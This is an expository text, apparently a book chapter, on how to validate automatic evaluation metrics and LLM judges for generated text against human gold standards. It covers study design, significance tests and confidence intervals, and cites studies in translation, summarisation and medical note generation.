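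One system in the study replaced nouns and verbs with dictionary synonyms without checking which sense of the word was meant, so it turned "wage floor" into "wage story". The judges gave it the highest fluency scores of all but poor adequacy scores. A single score therefore cannot rank such a system correctly on both fluency and adequacy.

There is a mathematical limit here too. If people's ratings of fluency and adequacy are uncorrelated, a metric's correlations with the two must satisfy

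r_fluency² + r_adequacy² ≤ 1

If fluency and adequacy are uncorrelated, a metric that reaches a correlation of 0.85 with human judgments of fluency can reach at most 0.53 for adequacy, which is in Reiter's low band. This condition is realistic for some tasks. In data from a 2004 summarisation contest, Graham found almost no correlation between the quality of a summary's language and how well it covered the source. On data like that, a metric that is excellent for judging language must be poor for judging content.

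### Learned metrics on unfamiliar text

The validity of learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT also depends on the ratings used to train them. These metrics estimate the score that past raters would have given, and the ratings are most informative when the new text resembles the texts those raters scored. Oliva and colleagues list limited generalisation to unseen domains and languages among the weaknesses of metrics that compare meanings through a language model.

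Gehrmann and colleagues report that learned metrics are strongly biased toward the dialects in their training data, which usually cover only a small part of a language. A system that writes good Scottish or Nigerian English could therefore get lower scores. Training on artificial mistakes causes a similar problem. Developers of metrics for factual accuracy often plant errors in correct texts, because real errors are expensive to find and label. The planted errors rarely resemble the ones that summarisation systems make, so a metric that learns to catch them can still miss real errors.

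Unfamiliar material may also be one reason learned metrics did poorly in the 2025 translation contest. Excluding the systems tuned to those metrics only raised COMET-22 to the level of BLEU, which it used to beat, so the tuning was probably not the only cause. Too much changed in the contest at once to tell whether the harder texts and more varied languages were responsible.

Learned metrics also held up when the method of human evaluation changed. For several years the contests collected ratings from 0 to 100, and developers trained metrics on them. Around 2021 the organisers switched to having experts mark and classify individual errors. Gehrmann and colleagues were surprised that metrics agreed much better with the experts than with the old ratings, even when the metrics had been trained on those ratings. It seems the old ratings were very noisy but contained a usable signal, which the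 metrics learned.

### When validity can be carried over

Taken strictly, Reiter's argument would require validating a metric again for every new batch of output, since no two tasks are identical and even batches from the same task differ. That would make metrics pointless, because their purpose is to replace some human evaluations. Applying the argument therefore requires some way to tell which changes affect whether an earlier validation still holds.

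Reiter and Belz wrote that experimental results generalise when a scientifically plausible model explains them and fits the data. In medicine, that model comes from biology. Because doctors know how HIV damages the body, they don't need a new validation study for every hospital. They also know when to worry, such as when a drug might harm patients in some way unrelated to the virus.

The intuition behind overlap metrics gives no guidance on whether a result for weather forecasts applies to medical summaries. Reiter and Belz suggested that psychologists' models of how people understand text might provide a better basis. They had only an intuition that their own results would hold for other short, simple texts without much variety, and they were "extremely cautious" about extending them to something like BabyTalk, a project to summarise clinical data about babies in intensive care.

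Their other requirement was evidence from varied domains, genres and technologies, which has begun to accumulate for a few metrics. METEOR resembles BLEU but also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, which is a reason to expect it to follow meaning more closely. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* found only one significant system-level correlation between a metric and human judgment, a correlation of 0.73 between METEOR and semantic adequacy. Researchers had reported similar findings for METEOR in translation and image captioning. Agreement across three fields is encouraging, although 0.73 only just reaches Reiter's medium band.

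Metrics based on natural language inference have a stronger rationale. An inference model predicts whether one statement follows from another, and a summary is faithful, more or less by definition, if everything in it follows from the source. Honovich and colleagues tested such models on summarisation, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrasing, and found that they beat many metrics designed specifically for faithfulness. A later study by Fabbri and colleagues found that question-answering metrics, which generate questions and compare the answers, do even better when tuned to the task. So a general metric can work across several tasks but may do worse on a given task than a metric tuned to it. Inference models also miss omissions, because a summary that leaves out the diagnosis still follows from the doctor's notes.

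A metric's failures on one task probably carry over to others more readily than its successes do. Gehrmann and colleagues use the working assumption that a type of failure found on one task is likely to occur on others. This makes sense when the metric's formula causes the failure. BLEU, for example, gives a wrong number the same small penalty in a prescription, a football report or a forecast, but its successes depend on which systems and texts were tested. The low correlations for news summaries recurred when Gao and Wan applied the same rating scheme to dialogue summaries.

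The amount of new evidence a researcher needs should then depend on what has changed. Callison-Burch and colleagues considered BLEU appropriate for tracking broad changes to a single translation system over time, or for comparing systems that work in similar ways. Most of the conditions behind the earlier validation still hold in those cases. They ruled it out for comparing radically different systems, for aspects of translation that BLEU measures badly, and for improvements that affect only a few sentences in the test set. For example, a developer who fixes how a system translates negation may remove its most dangerous error but see almost no change in the score.

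## Deciding what the metric has to predict

Researchers validating a metric must first choose the gold standard. They can ask members of the public to rate the texts, ask experts to rate them, have experts mark the errors, observe people using the texts for a task, or deploy the system and measure what changes. Each method generally comes closer to what users care about than the one before it, and costs more.

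A researcher might hope that a cheap gold standard will do because it agrees fairly well with an expensive one. Unfortunately, correlations don't pass reliably along a chain. If a metric correlates with ratings at a, and the ratings correlate with real usefulness at b, then the metric's correlation with usefulness can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If a metric's correlation with ratings is 0.85 and the ratings' correlation with usefulness is 0.70, the metric's correlation with usefulness could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.97. If the ratings' correlation with usefulness is 0.50, the range starts just below zero. A metric could therefore meet Reiter's threshold when tested against ratings and still be no help in finding the most useful system.

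### Five possible gold standards

Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, can rate many texts quickly, and their ratings suit questions that any reader can answer, such as whether a text is easy to follow. In his 2026 paper, Reiter observes that rating scales seem to work less well for finding problems of meaning and context in high-quality LLM texts, especially with crowdworkers, who may cheat by using an LLM. A researcher who validated an LLM judge against crowdworkers' ratings could therefore be comparing one model with another.

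Ratings can also fail to separate systems. In *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024) discuss an evaluation in which people's ratings did not distinguish the referring expressions of the best neural models from those of a simple rule-based program. They suspected the problem was relying on ratings alone, and proposed also giving participants a task.

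Experts can judge things the public can't, such as whether a summary leaves out a symptom the next doctor needs to know about. But an expert's rating is still an opinion from someone who doesn't have to act on the text, and a single number doesn't show what was wrong with it.

Error annotation deals with the second problem. Experts mark each mistake and usually classify it, so anyone who doubts a mark can check it against the source. Reiter reports that more evaluations now work this way. The researcher still has to turn the marks into a score. If every error counts equally, a morphine dose overstated tenfold affects the score only as much as a mistake about the patient's hobbies.

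Extrinsic evaluation measures task performance, such as how fast people find an object or which treatment they choose, rather than opinions. But participants usually work on invented or old cases, and they know their answers have no real consequences.

Impact evaluation removes the artificial setting. Reiter's example is STOP, a program that wrote letters advising smokers how to quit, based on their answers to a questionnaire. He and his colleagues randomly assigned 2,553 smokers to receive a STOP letter, a fixed letter or a thank-you letter. Six months later they asked who had stopped smoking and checked the answers with a saliva test. STOP was not effective. The fixed letter had the highest quitting rate, although the difference was not statistically significant.

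Commercial websites can run similar experiments on a larger scale. Russell and Gillespie randomly assigned 88,106 visitors to an online shop to see customer reviews translated by either a general translation system or one customised for the site. The customised system raised the proportion of visitors who bought something by 8.7%.

Impact evaluation has drawbacks as a gold standard. Different systems usually serve different users, so there is often no common set of texts to score. The outcome also depends on many things besides the text, so a disappointing result may not show what to fix. Reiter doesn't expect impact evaluation in every paper, and thinks it is inappropriate for theoretical or speculative work.

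### When the gold standards disagree

In an experiment on presenting patient data, published in 2005, 40 neonatal intensive care doctors and nurses viewed medical scenarios on a screen and chose suitable actions from a list of 18. Half the scenarios appeared as graphs and half as text written by two human experts, who described the patient's state without interpreting it. The staff chose more of the appropriate actions with the text, and were just as fast, but most preferred the graphs. A hospital that asked only for their opinions would have picked the display that led to worse decisions.

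In *When a Graph is Poorer than 100 Words*, van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues added computer-generated descriptions to the comparison. Staff made the best decisions with the human-written text, and did at least as well with the computer-generated text as with the graphs.

People can also misjudge speed. Reiter's blog post *More on evaluating impact* describes a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, half of them with LLM tools. The tools increased completion time by 19%, yet the developers thought they were helpful. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, but developers could misjudge newer tools in the same way.

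The experiment on referring expressions shows a similar gap between metrics and outcomes, since no metric predicted how well people performed. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (Belz and Gatt, 2008) compared 15 systems in two experiments, each with 30 participants and 2,250 trials. In the second, participants read a description before calling up the pictures, which let Belz and Gatt time reading and identification separately. BLEU and NIST correlated with each other at 0.94, and reading time correlated with identification time at 0.80, but BLEU correlated with identification time at only 0.04.

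The only significant correlation between similarity to human descriptions and performance was in the wrong direction, with people taking longer to read the output of systems with better NIST scores (a correlation of 0.54). People were also slower to identify objects when systems scored higher on minimality, the share of descriptions that used as few properties as possible to pick out the object (a correlation of 0.56), though researchers had often named minimality as a goal for such systems. The minimality result may depend heavily on one system whose descriptions were all minimal, since no other system in the second experiment scored above about 20%.

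Participants' error rates on the task did not differ significantly between systems in either experiment, and the error rates from the two experiments did not correlate with each other. A metric cannot be expected to predict differences that the gold standard did not detect, so the results for errors are weak evidence against the metrics. The systems did differ significantly in reading and identification times.

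A researcher evaluating a conversational system could replace the human users with a language model that plays the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether this works for health questions. They asked 1,298 UK adults to assess medical scenarios as if they were at home. Participants had to name relevant conditions and decide what care they needed, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever sources they liked.

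| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLM given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated user with an LLM | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real user with an LLM | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did better than the LLM users at naming conditions and about as well at choosing care. The simulation was too optimistic, and no simple correction would have fixed it. Across the scenarios, simulated users' scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real users' scores, and their scores for choosing care only weakly predicted real users' scores.

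Conversations with real people went wrong in ways that the simulation did not reproduce well. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Simulated users also varied much less than real ones. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did.

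Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did when using a model. On some topics, a model answered more than 80% of medical licensing questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

Bean and colleagues collected the data in autumn 2024, and current models may well do better with real users. The participants were also acting out a scenario, without the worry of being ill, so even this experiment was not an impact evaluation. Ideally, Reiter would like studies of real patients asking about their own health.

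### Consultation notes

A gold standard for a particular application can be based on the work the text is supposed to save. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues did this in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022) for programs that summarise doctor-patient conversations for the medical record. A doctor would have to correct such a note before filing it, so they measured how long the corrections took.

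They had reason to avoid an elaborate rating scale. In an earlier study by Moen and colleagues, three experts rated 40 generated clinical notes on 30 criteria and found the scale too difficult and detailed.

Moramarco and colleagues used 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each. Five practising general practitioners listened to every recording and took their own notes. For each consultation they then corrected five notes, four from a pool of ten summarisation models and one by the consulting doctor. They did not know that a doctor had written one of the notes. They listed every incorrect statement and every omission, and flagged those serious enough to create legal liability. The work took each of them about 30 hours.

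On average, evaluators took 136 seconds to correct a generated note, and found 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions. They took 97 seconds to correct a human note, and found 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions. In one human note, the doctor had written that the patient's wife and children were also vomiting, when the patient had said only one child was. In another, a senior clinician who reviewed the corrections judged the supposed errors to be reasonable inferences by the doctor.

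The evaluators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.54 for both editing times and incorrect statements, and 0.37 for omissions. Krippendorff considers 0.667 the lowest conceivable limit for acceptable agreement. Some doctors record every detail and others only the main facts, so they disagreed most about what was missing. To deal with this, Moramarco and colleagues averaged the five evaluators' results.

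They then correlated these results with 18 metrics, some in several versions. The table gives Spearman coefficients for some of these, with signs adjusted so that a positive number always means agreement. For each metric, they scored a note against three human-made references and kept the highest score.

| Metric | Editing time | Incorrect statements | Omissions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Edit distance (characters) | 0.654 | 0.555 | 0.697 |
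| BERTScore | 0.590 | 0.552 | 0.676 |
| METEOR | 0.581 | 0.463 | 0.699 |
| BLEU | 0.565 | 0.453 | 0.686 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.551 | 0.416 | 0.688 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.427 | 0.745 | 0.375 |

Edit distance, BERTScore and METEOR did best in most of the comparisons. Edit distance does not measure meaning, but Moramarco and colleagues suggest that it may have done well because, like editing time, it reflects how much work a note needs.

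The bottom two rows show that the best metric depends on the target. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Its precision version penalises material in the note that the reference lacks, so it was good at predicting false statements and poor at predicting omissions. The recall version penalises reference material missing from the note, so it was good at predicting omissions and poor at predicting false statements. A hospital would choose between them according to whether it worried more about invented or missing symptoms.

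The choice of reference mattered just as much. One of the three references was the evaluator's corrected version of the same note, and against it edit distance correlated with editing time at 0.780. That figure has little practical use, because a corrected version exists only after a clinician has done the editing. Against the consulting doctor's own note, which a developer could collect in advance, the correlation fell to 0.547. Counting the sentences in a note gave a correlation of 0.413. With the doctor's note as the reference, only edit distance, BERTScore and METEOR did better than that count, METEOR by 0.002. A metric designed to compare medical concepts correlated at 0.334.

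Editing time is also a flawed gold standard because it doesn't reflect how serious an error is. A doctor who notices a tenfold overdose can correct it with one keystroke, while a harmless but long-winded note may take minutes to edit. The evaluators had flagged critical errors, but the correlations used editing times and counts of all errors, so the results don't show whether any metric can detect dangerous notes.

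Moramarco later studied one of these systems in use, in a doctoral thesis that Reiter summarises. Over seven months, twenty clinicians edited the system's summaries in real consultations. Editing was 9% faster than writing summaries by hand, and the edited summaries contained slightly fewer mistakes. Reiter considers the saving relatively small and possibly not worth the cost of the tool. The experiment with mock consultations could help a developer choose between models, but it did not compare editing with writing a note from scratch, so it could not show whether the tool was worth using.

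### Experts and crowdworkers

A metric can appear valid against one group of raters and worthless against another, even when both groups rate the same texts on the same scale. This can be checked with SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries produced by 16 systems from 100 articles. Each summary has separate ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

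Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had an LLM judge score all the summaries and correlated its scores with each panel's average ratings. The correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and from 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers, depending on the quality rated.

A better judge would probably not have predicted the crowdworkers' ratings any better. Narayanan tried six models from the same family, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. Average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

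The crowdworkers were not answering at random, because each one's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at more than 0.6. To find out what their ratings depended on, Narayanan calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the variation that is explained by sorting the summaries into groups:

η² = Σⱼ nⱼ(ȳⱼ − ȳ)² / Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the rating of summary i, ȳ is the average of all ratings, and ȳⱼ is the average for the nⱼ summaries in group j. When Narayanan grouped the summaries by the system that generated them, η² was between 0.18 and 0.34 for the experts. For the crowdworkers it was between 0.006 and 0.012, about the 0.009 expected by chance. When the summaries were grouped by source article, the crowdworkers' η² was between 0.11 and 0.16, compared with about 0.06 expected by chance. The crowdworkers' ratings therefore depended partly on the source article, but not detectably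 on the system.

Researchers usually check a gold standard by measuring its reliability, which is how consistent the ratings are with one another. Both panels passed this check, with reliabilities of about 0.8 for their average ratings. Reliability limits how high a metric's correlation with the ratings can go, but it doesn't show that the ratings measure the intended quality. If all five crowdworkers had rated how interesting the news story was, for example, their ratings would be consistent but useless for choosing a summariser. Hiring more crowdworkers would make the averages more reliable without making them more relevant to that choice.

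Narayanan doesn't know why the panels differed. The experts did a second round of rating in which they could see one another's first scores, while the crowdworkers did a single anonymous round, so expertise may not be the only cause. The results show that a correlation "with human judgment" means little unless the researcher says which humans, though they don't prove that the experts were right. Calculating η² before the validation study is an easy way to check whether a panel's ratings distinguish the systems.

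In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in machine translations that crowdworkers had already scored, and the two methods ranked the systems substantially differently. SummEval had also found almost no correlation between its crowdworker and expert ratings, and used the expert ratings for its analysis.

### Human evaluations that fail to replicate

An advocate of automatic metrics can reply that human evaluation isn't reliable enough to be the gold standard. BLEU gives the same output the same score every time. If people's judgments change when someone repeats the experiment, the same metric could fail a validation study and then pass a repeat of it.

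The evidence for this objection is strong. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) estimated that only about 5% of human evaluations in language processing could be repeated from public information alone, and about 20% with the authors' help. In a random sample of 26 experiments, only 14 made clear how many people took part.

They also collected results from experiments that researchers had managed to repeat. No repetition reproduced all of the original system rankings. For single criteria, such as grammatical correctness, they compared 13 rankings from the original studies with those from the repetitions. Three were identical, three were exactly reversed, and the other seven had Spearman coefficients between 0.20 and 0.73. In the reversed cases, Pearson's r was also exactly −1, which suggests that there were only two systems to rank,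 so a single swap was enough to reverse the order.

Part of the trouble is how researchers run the experiments. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, found flaws in all six experiments they had selected to repeat. One script would have shown participants the second system's output twice and never shown them the third's, though its authors said the mistake was introduced after the experiment. In other cases, researchers had thrown out ratings using rules they made up as they went. One such rule removed so many dissenting ratings that agreement between the raters looked far higher than it was.

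Better procedure would prevent many of these mistakes. Thomson and colleagues recommend running a pilot, having a second person check the code, and recording the plan in advance, including the rules for excluding data. Belz and colleagues want researchers to publish everything needed to repeat an experiment, and to test whether a new evaluation method gives reproducible results before relying on it. Their evidence suggests that reproducible results are possible, since the original and repeated scores differed little on the simplest task, deciding which of two positions a text supported.

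Disagreement is harder to fix when the judgments are more complex. The doctors who disagreed about omissions had training, weekly supervision and a carefully designed task, but still had different ideas of what belongs in a note. A small human evaluation that nobody has repeated is therefore a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a metric.

Switching to metrics alone would not solve the problem, because repeatability is not evidence of quality. A program that counted the letters in a text would be perfectly repeatable. A metric still has to be validated against something, and if the evidence from people is unreliable, researchers need better evidence. This need is growing because researchers increasingly use human evaluation to check LLM judges, as *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) notes. Meanwhile, *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson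 and colleagues, 2025) reports a new round of repeated experiments, which for the first time included extra "sanity-check" evaluations by LLMs.

### How often researchers measure impact

Reiter's estimate that about 0.1% of papers include an impact evaluation comes from a search of the ACL Anthology in March 2025, when it held 105,850 papers. He first read the abstracts of 122 papers from the industry track of a large 2024 conference, where such evaluations seemed most likely, and found ten papers with impact data. He used these to choose terms such as "A/B test" and "deployed" for searching the whole archive. The search returned 537 papers, of which 41 qualified. Four industry-track papers that the search had missed brought the total to 45, or 0.04% of the archive.

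The search terms had found only six of the ten industry papers. If they missed the same share everywhere, the true figure would be about 0.07%. Reiter puts the likely range at 0.05% to 0.2%.

Only 14 of the 45 papers gave the impact evaluation at least half a page and a table or figure. One paper described its metric scores in detail, then reported in a few sentences that delivery defects fell by 8.79% in an A/B test. Reiter found the A/B test result far more impressive than the metric scores.

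Companies probably run more impact evaluations than they publish. Several people from industry told Reiter that their employers run them but keep the results confidential, and he adds that companies are very reluctant to publish bad news about their products. Even the published studies could rarely validate a metric directly. Of the 45 papers, 37 used A/B tests, which typically compare a new system with the old one, but a system-level correlation needs at least five systems.

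## Designing the study and calculating the correlation

After choosing a gold standard, researchers have to select the texts, collect the judgments and work out what they can conclude from the results. Reiter's 2018 blog post *How to Validate Metrics* lists the features that distinguished good validation studies from poor ones in his review of BLEU.

### Systems, texts and raters

The texts should be computer-generated. Reiter found that some studies of image captioning tested a metric on captions written by people, often crowdworkers. A metric that matches human judgments of those captions may not match human judgments of computer-generated ones, which can contain different mistakes. He accepts a mixture if most of the texts are computer-generated.

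The systems should also use different technologies, because a study of one technology supports the metric only for that technology. In *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics*, Wei (2019) suggests combining simple baselines with the best current systems and adding a few variants of one system, such as copies trained on less data.

Weak baselines have a drawback, though, because a wider range of quality raises the correlation by itself. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) compared two sets of rated news summaries, one chosen to cover a wide range of metric scores and the other chosen at random. Metrics generally correlated better with the ratings in the first set, probably because good and bad summaries were easier to tell apart. If developers will use a metric to choose among strong systems,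 the study should also report a correlation for the strong systems alone.

Raters differ in severity, so researchers need to balance who rates what. If a harsh rater judges most of system A's texts, A will look worse than it is. A common solution is a Latin square. With five systems, five inputs and five raters, the first rater judges system A's output for input 1, system B's output for input 2, and so on. The second rater judges B's output for input 1, C's output for input 2, and so on. Each rater judges every system once and every input once, so a harsh rater lowers all the systems' averages equally.

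Wei describes a method from the WMT contests for deciding how many ratings each text needs. Researchers first collect about 100 ratings for each of a few translations. They check how closely the average of the first five, ten or fifteen ratings matches the average of the rest. They then choose the smallest number that matches well enough and collect that many ratings for each of the other translations.

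Reiter also wants studies to report how much the raters agreed, usually with a kappa score, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Poor agreement may result from the rating task rather than the raters. *RankME* (2018) reports that ratings became more consistent when people compared several texts on a continuous scale.

Researchers disagree about how many questions to ask raters. Wei recommends a single question about quality, partly because the translation contests had tried and abandoned separate questions about adequacy and fluency. The checklist in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) tells researchers to tie each metric to a named quality, such as factual accuracy, and to validate LLM judges separately for each one. The second approach is safer outside translation because metrics there have often predicted one quality and not another.

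### Average scores and single texts

A metric can be very good at comparing systems even when it is nearly useless for comparing individual texts. In this invented study, five systems each respond to the same two inputs. People rate the texts from 1 to 5, and the metric scores them from 0 to 100.

| System | Input 1: rating | Input 1: metric | Input 2: rating | Input 2: metric | Average rating | Average metric |
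|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 42 | 3 | 38 | 2.0 | 40 |
| B | 4 | 43 | 1 | 49 | 2.5 | 46 |
| C | 2 | 52 | 4 | 48 | 3.0 | 50 |
| D | 5 | 51 | 2 | 57 | 3.5 | 54 |
| E | 3 | 62 | 5 | 58 | 4.0 | 60 |

The system-level correlation, calculated from the last two columns, is 0.997. For the text-level correlation, Deutsch and colleagues calculate r across the systems separately for each input and average the results. In this example, r is 0.18 for both inputs. Some researchers instead pool all the texts, which here also gives 0.18.

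In every row, the metric gives the higher score to the text that people liked less. Averaging each system's two scores cancels out these mistakes and leaves only the differences between systems. A company could therefore rely on this metric to decide which of the five systems to buy, but not to hold back system B's bad texts, because the metric scores the good one lower.

The first company needs a high system-level correlation, while the second needs a high text-level one. A high text-level correlation is also needed by a developer looking for bad outputs to study, or for a program that generates several drafts and keeps the best. Wei found a contrast similar to the invented example in translation into English, where BLEU's correlations were above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for single sentences.

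The 2018 paper *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, by Anastasia Shimorina, examined how this choice affects results outside translation. Nine systems had turned the same 223 sets of facts into text, and three crowdworkers rated each text for semantic adequacy, grammaticality and fluency. Shimorina calculated Spearman correlations between these ratings and the metrics BLEU, METEOR and TER at both system and text level. At system level, only METEOR's correlation with adequacy was statistically significant. At text level, all the correlations were significant, and METEOR's correlation with adequacy was 0.73.

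The results differ in significance mostly because one analysis had nine points and the other about 2,000. With 2,000 independent points, even a correlation of 0.05 would be significant. Shimorina concluded that text-level correlation is more relevant to NLG because it better supports error analysis. That is true for debugging, but researchers who use a metric to claim that one system is better than another need system-level evidence. Wei recommends reporting both.

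Wei also suggests reading the texts on which the metric and the raters disagree most, since five or ten are often enough to show what is going wrong. In one Chinese-to-English example, the reference was "lanzmann wrote ." and the output left the name in Chinese characters. People rated the output very low, but it scored 0.707 on a single-sentence version of BLEU because the rest of the short sentence matched the reference.

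### What a handful of systems can show

Reiter asks researchers to report whether each correlation is statistically significant. The usual test for Pearson's r assumes that the true correlation is zero and calculates

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where n is the number of systems. With seven systems, t must be above 2.57 or below −2.57 to be significant in a two-tailed test at the 5% level. That corresponds to an r of about 0.75 in either direction.

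A significant result is evidence against a true correlation of zero, but it doesn't show that the true correlation is high. For that, researchers need a confidence interval. The sampling error of r is lopsided near 1, because r can't go any higher, so they first apply the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale until the error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

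If a metric reaches a correlation of 0.85 on seven systems, z is 1.256 and its standard error is 0.5. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.276 to 2.236. Converting both ends back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) gives an interval for the correlation from 0.27 to 0.98. A metric that has just met Reiter's threshold could therefore have a true correlation well inside his low band.

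| Systems | r needed for significance | 95% interval for an observed r of 0.85 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.88 | −0.13 to 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.27 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.43 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.75 to 0.91 |

With Reiter's minimum of five systems, an r of 0.85 is not statistically significant. Its whole confidence interval would lie above 0.70 only with at least 29 systems. Spearman's coefficient has a slightly larger error, so a value of 0.85 from seven systems has a confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.98. Rating more texts makes each system's average more precise but doesn't increase n, which is the number of systems.

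Deutsch and colleagues point out that the Fisher method assumes normally distributed scores, but the scores in their summarisation data were not normally distributed. They recommend bootstrapping, in which a program repeatedly draws a random sample of systems and inputs from the original data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the correlation each time. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The program should resample both systems and inputs, because a future user of the metric will have new systems and new inputs.

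To test this, they split each dataset in half, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation found in the other. In one dataset, it did so 94% of the time when they resampled both systems and inputs, 80% when they resampled only systems, and 68% when they resampled only inputs. They treated 95% as ideal, which is too strict because the second half's correlation has its own sampling error. A correct 95% interval for the true value would contain that correlation only about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling both gives a conservative interval, but resampling only inputs still makes the correlation look much more certain than it is.

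The intervals for real metrics were wide. On SummEval, ROUGE-2's system-level Kendall coefficient had an interval from −0.09 to 0.84. Deutsch and colleagues calculate that ROUGE-2 could be ordering anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs wrongly, though they think the extremes are unlikely.

### Comparing several metrics

A researcher who tests many metrics will probably find one that looks good by luck. If 20 metrics have no relationship with human judgment and their results are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant correlation at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

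The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 metrics, each result must be significant at 0.25%, so with seven systems r must exceed 0.93. An r of 0.85, which would be significant if only one metric were tested, is no longer significant. The correction is stricter than necessary when metrics resemble one another, as most do, because 20 similar metrics don't provide 20 independent chances of a fluke.

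A correction for multiple comparisons works only if readers know how many metrics the researcher tried. In his 2024 lecture, Reiter said that calculating dozens of metrics and reporting only the best invalidates the results. He advised using a few and reporting all of them. Even when all are reported, the metric with the highest correlation will tend to do worse on a second set of systems, because luck helped it come first. Its result on that second set is therefore a better test.

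Choosing between two metrics requires a different test. Both are compared with the same human ratings, so their correlations are not independent. Reiter passes on a recommendation by Graham and Baldwin to use the Williams test. If r₁ and r₂ are the two metrics' correlations with the ratings and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, then

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √{ (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / [ 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³ ] }

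Suppose two metrics correlate with the ratings of 20 systems at 0.90 and 0.80. The difference is significant if the metrics correlate with each other at 0.95 (t = 3.27, above the required 2.11), but it could easily be chance if they correlate at only 0.70 (t = 1.37). When two metrics usually agree, the choice of systems tends to raise or lower their correlations with human ratings together, so chance is less likely to produce a gap between them.

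The Williams test often misses real differences between metrics when both correlations are modest. Deutsch and colleagues made a deliberately worse version of ROUGE-1 that used only a random share of each summary's words, and the test almost never detected that the full version was better. They also ran the test on 231 pairs of metrics from the 2019 translation contest, where correlations averaged about 0.9, and it found 81 significant differences. When they lowered the correlations to an average of 0.6, it found three.

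For summarisation, they recommend a permutation test instead. The test puts the two metrics on the same scale, randomly swaps their scores for individual summaries, and recalculates the difference between their correlations. After many repetitions, it counts how often random swapping produces a difference at least as large as the real one.

### Noisy ratings

Even a perfect metric can't correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. If the errors in the metric and the ratings are unrelated, then

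observed r = true r × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the texts or systems rather than from random error. If a metric always gives the same text the same score and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the highest expected correlation between them is √0.5, or about 0.71. An expected correlation of 0.85 requires ratings with a reliability of at least 0.72. The correlation in a small sample can still exceed the limit by chance.

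Using more raters raises the limit on the correlation. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the average of ratings from k similar raters has a reliability of 0.4k/(1 + 0.4(k − 1)). The limit is therefore 0.63 with one rater and 0.88 with five. Averaging over texts also reduces noise, so ratings that are too unreliable for judging a metric on single texts may be good enough for comparing systems.

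*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows how to estimate the limit from a single round of ratings. The method takes the variance of the texts' average ratings, subtracts the part that disagreement between raters would produce, and divides the remainder by the original variance. The square root of the result is the estimated limit. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

The calculation helps researchers tell whether a low correlation comes from the metric or the ratings. Cumlin applied it to a program that predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech. For recordings with bursts of distortion, the program's correlation with the ratings was 0.39, and the limit was 0.70. Noise in the ratings therefore explained part of the poor result, but the program still had room to improve.

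### Constant bias

Correlation can't show that a metric scores every text too high, because adding the same amount to every score leaves r unchanged. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, for example, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, mark short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu had built the answers from known points, so the correct marks were certain. Over 180 answers, the model's totals correlated with the correct ones at 0.921 but were too high by an average of 0.46 points. The model accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

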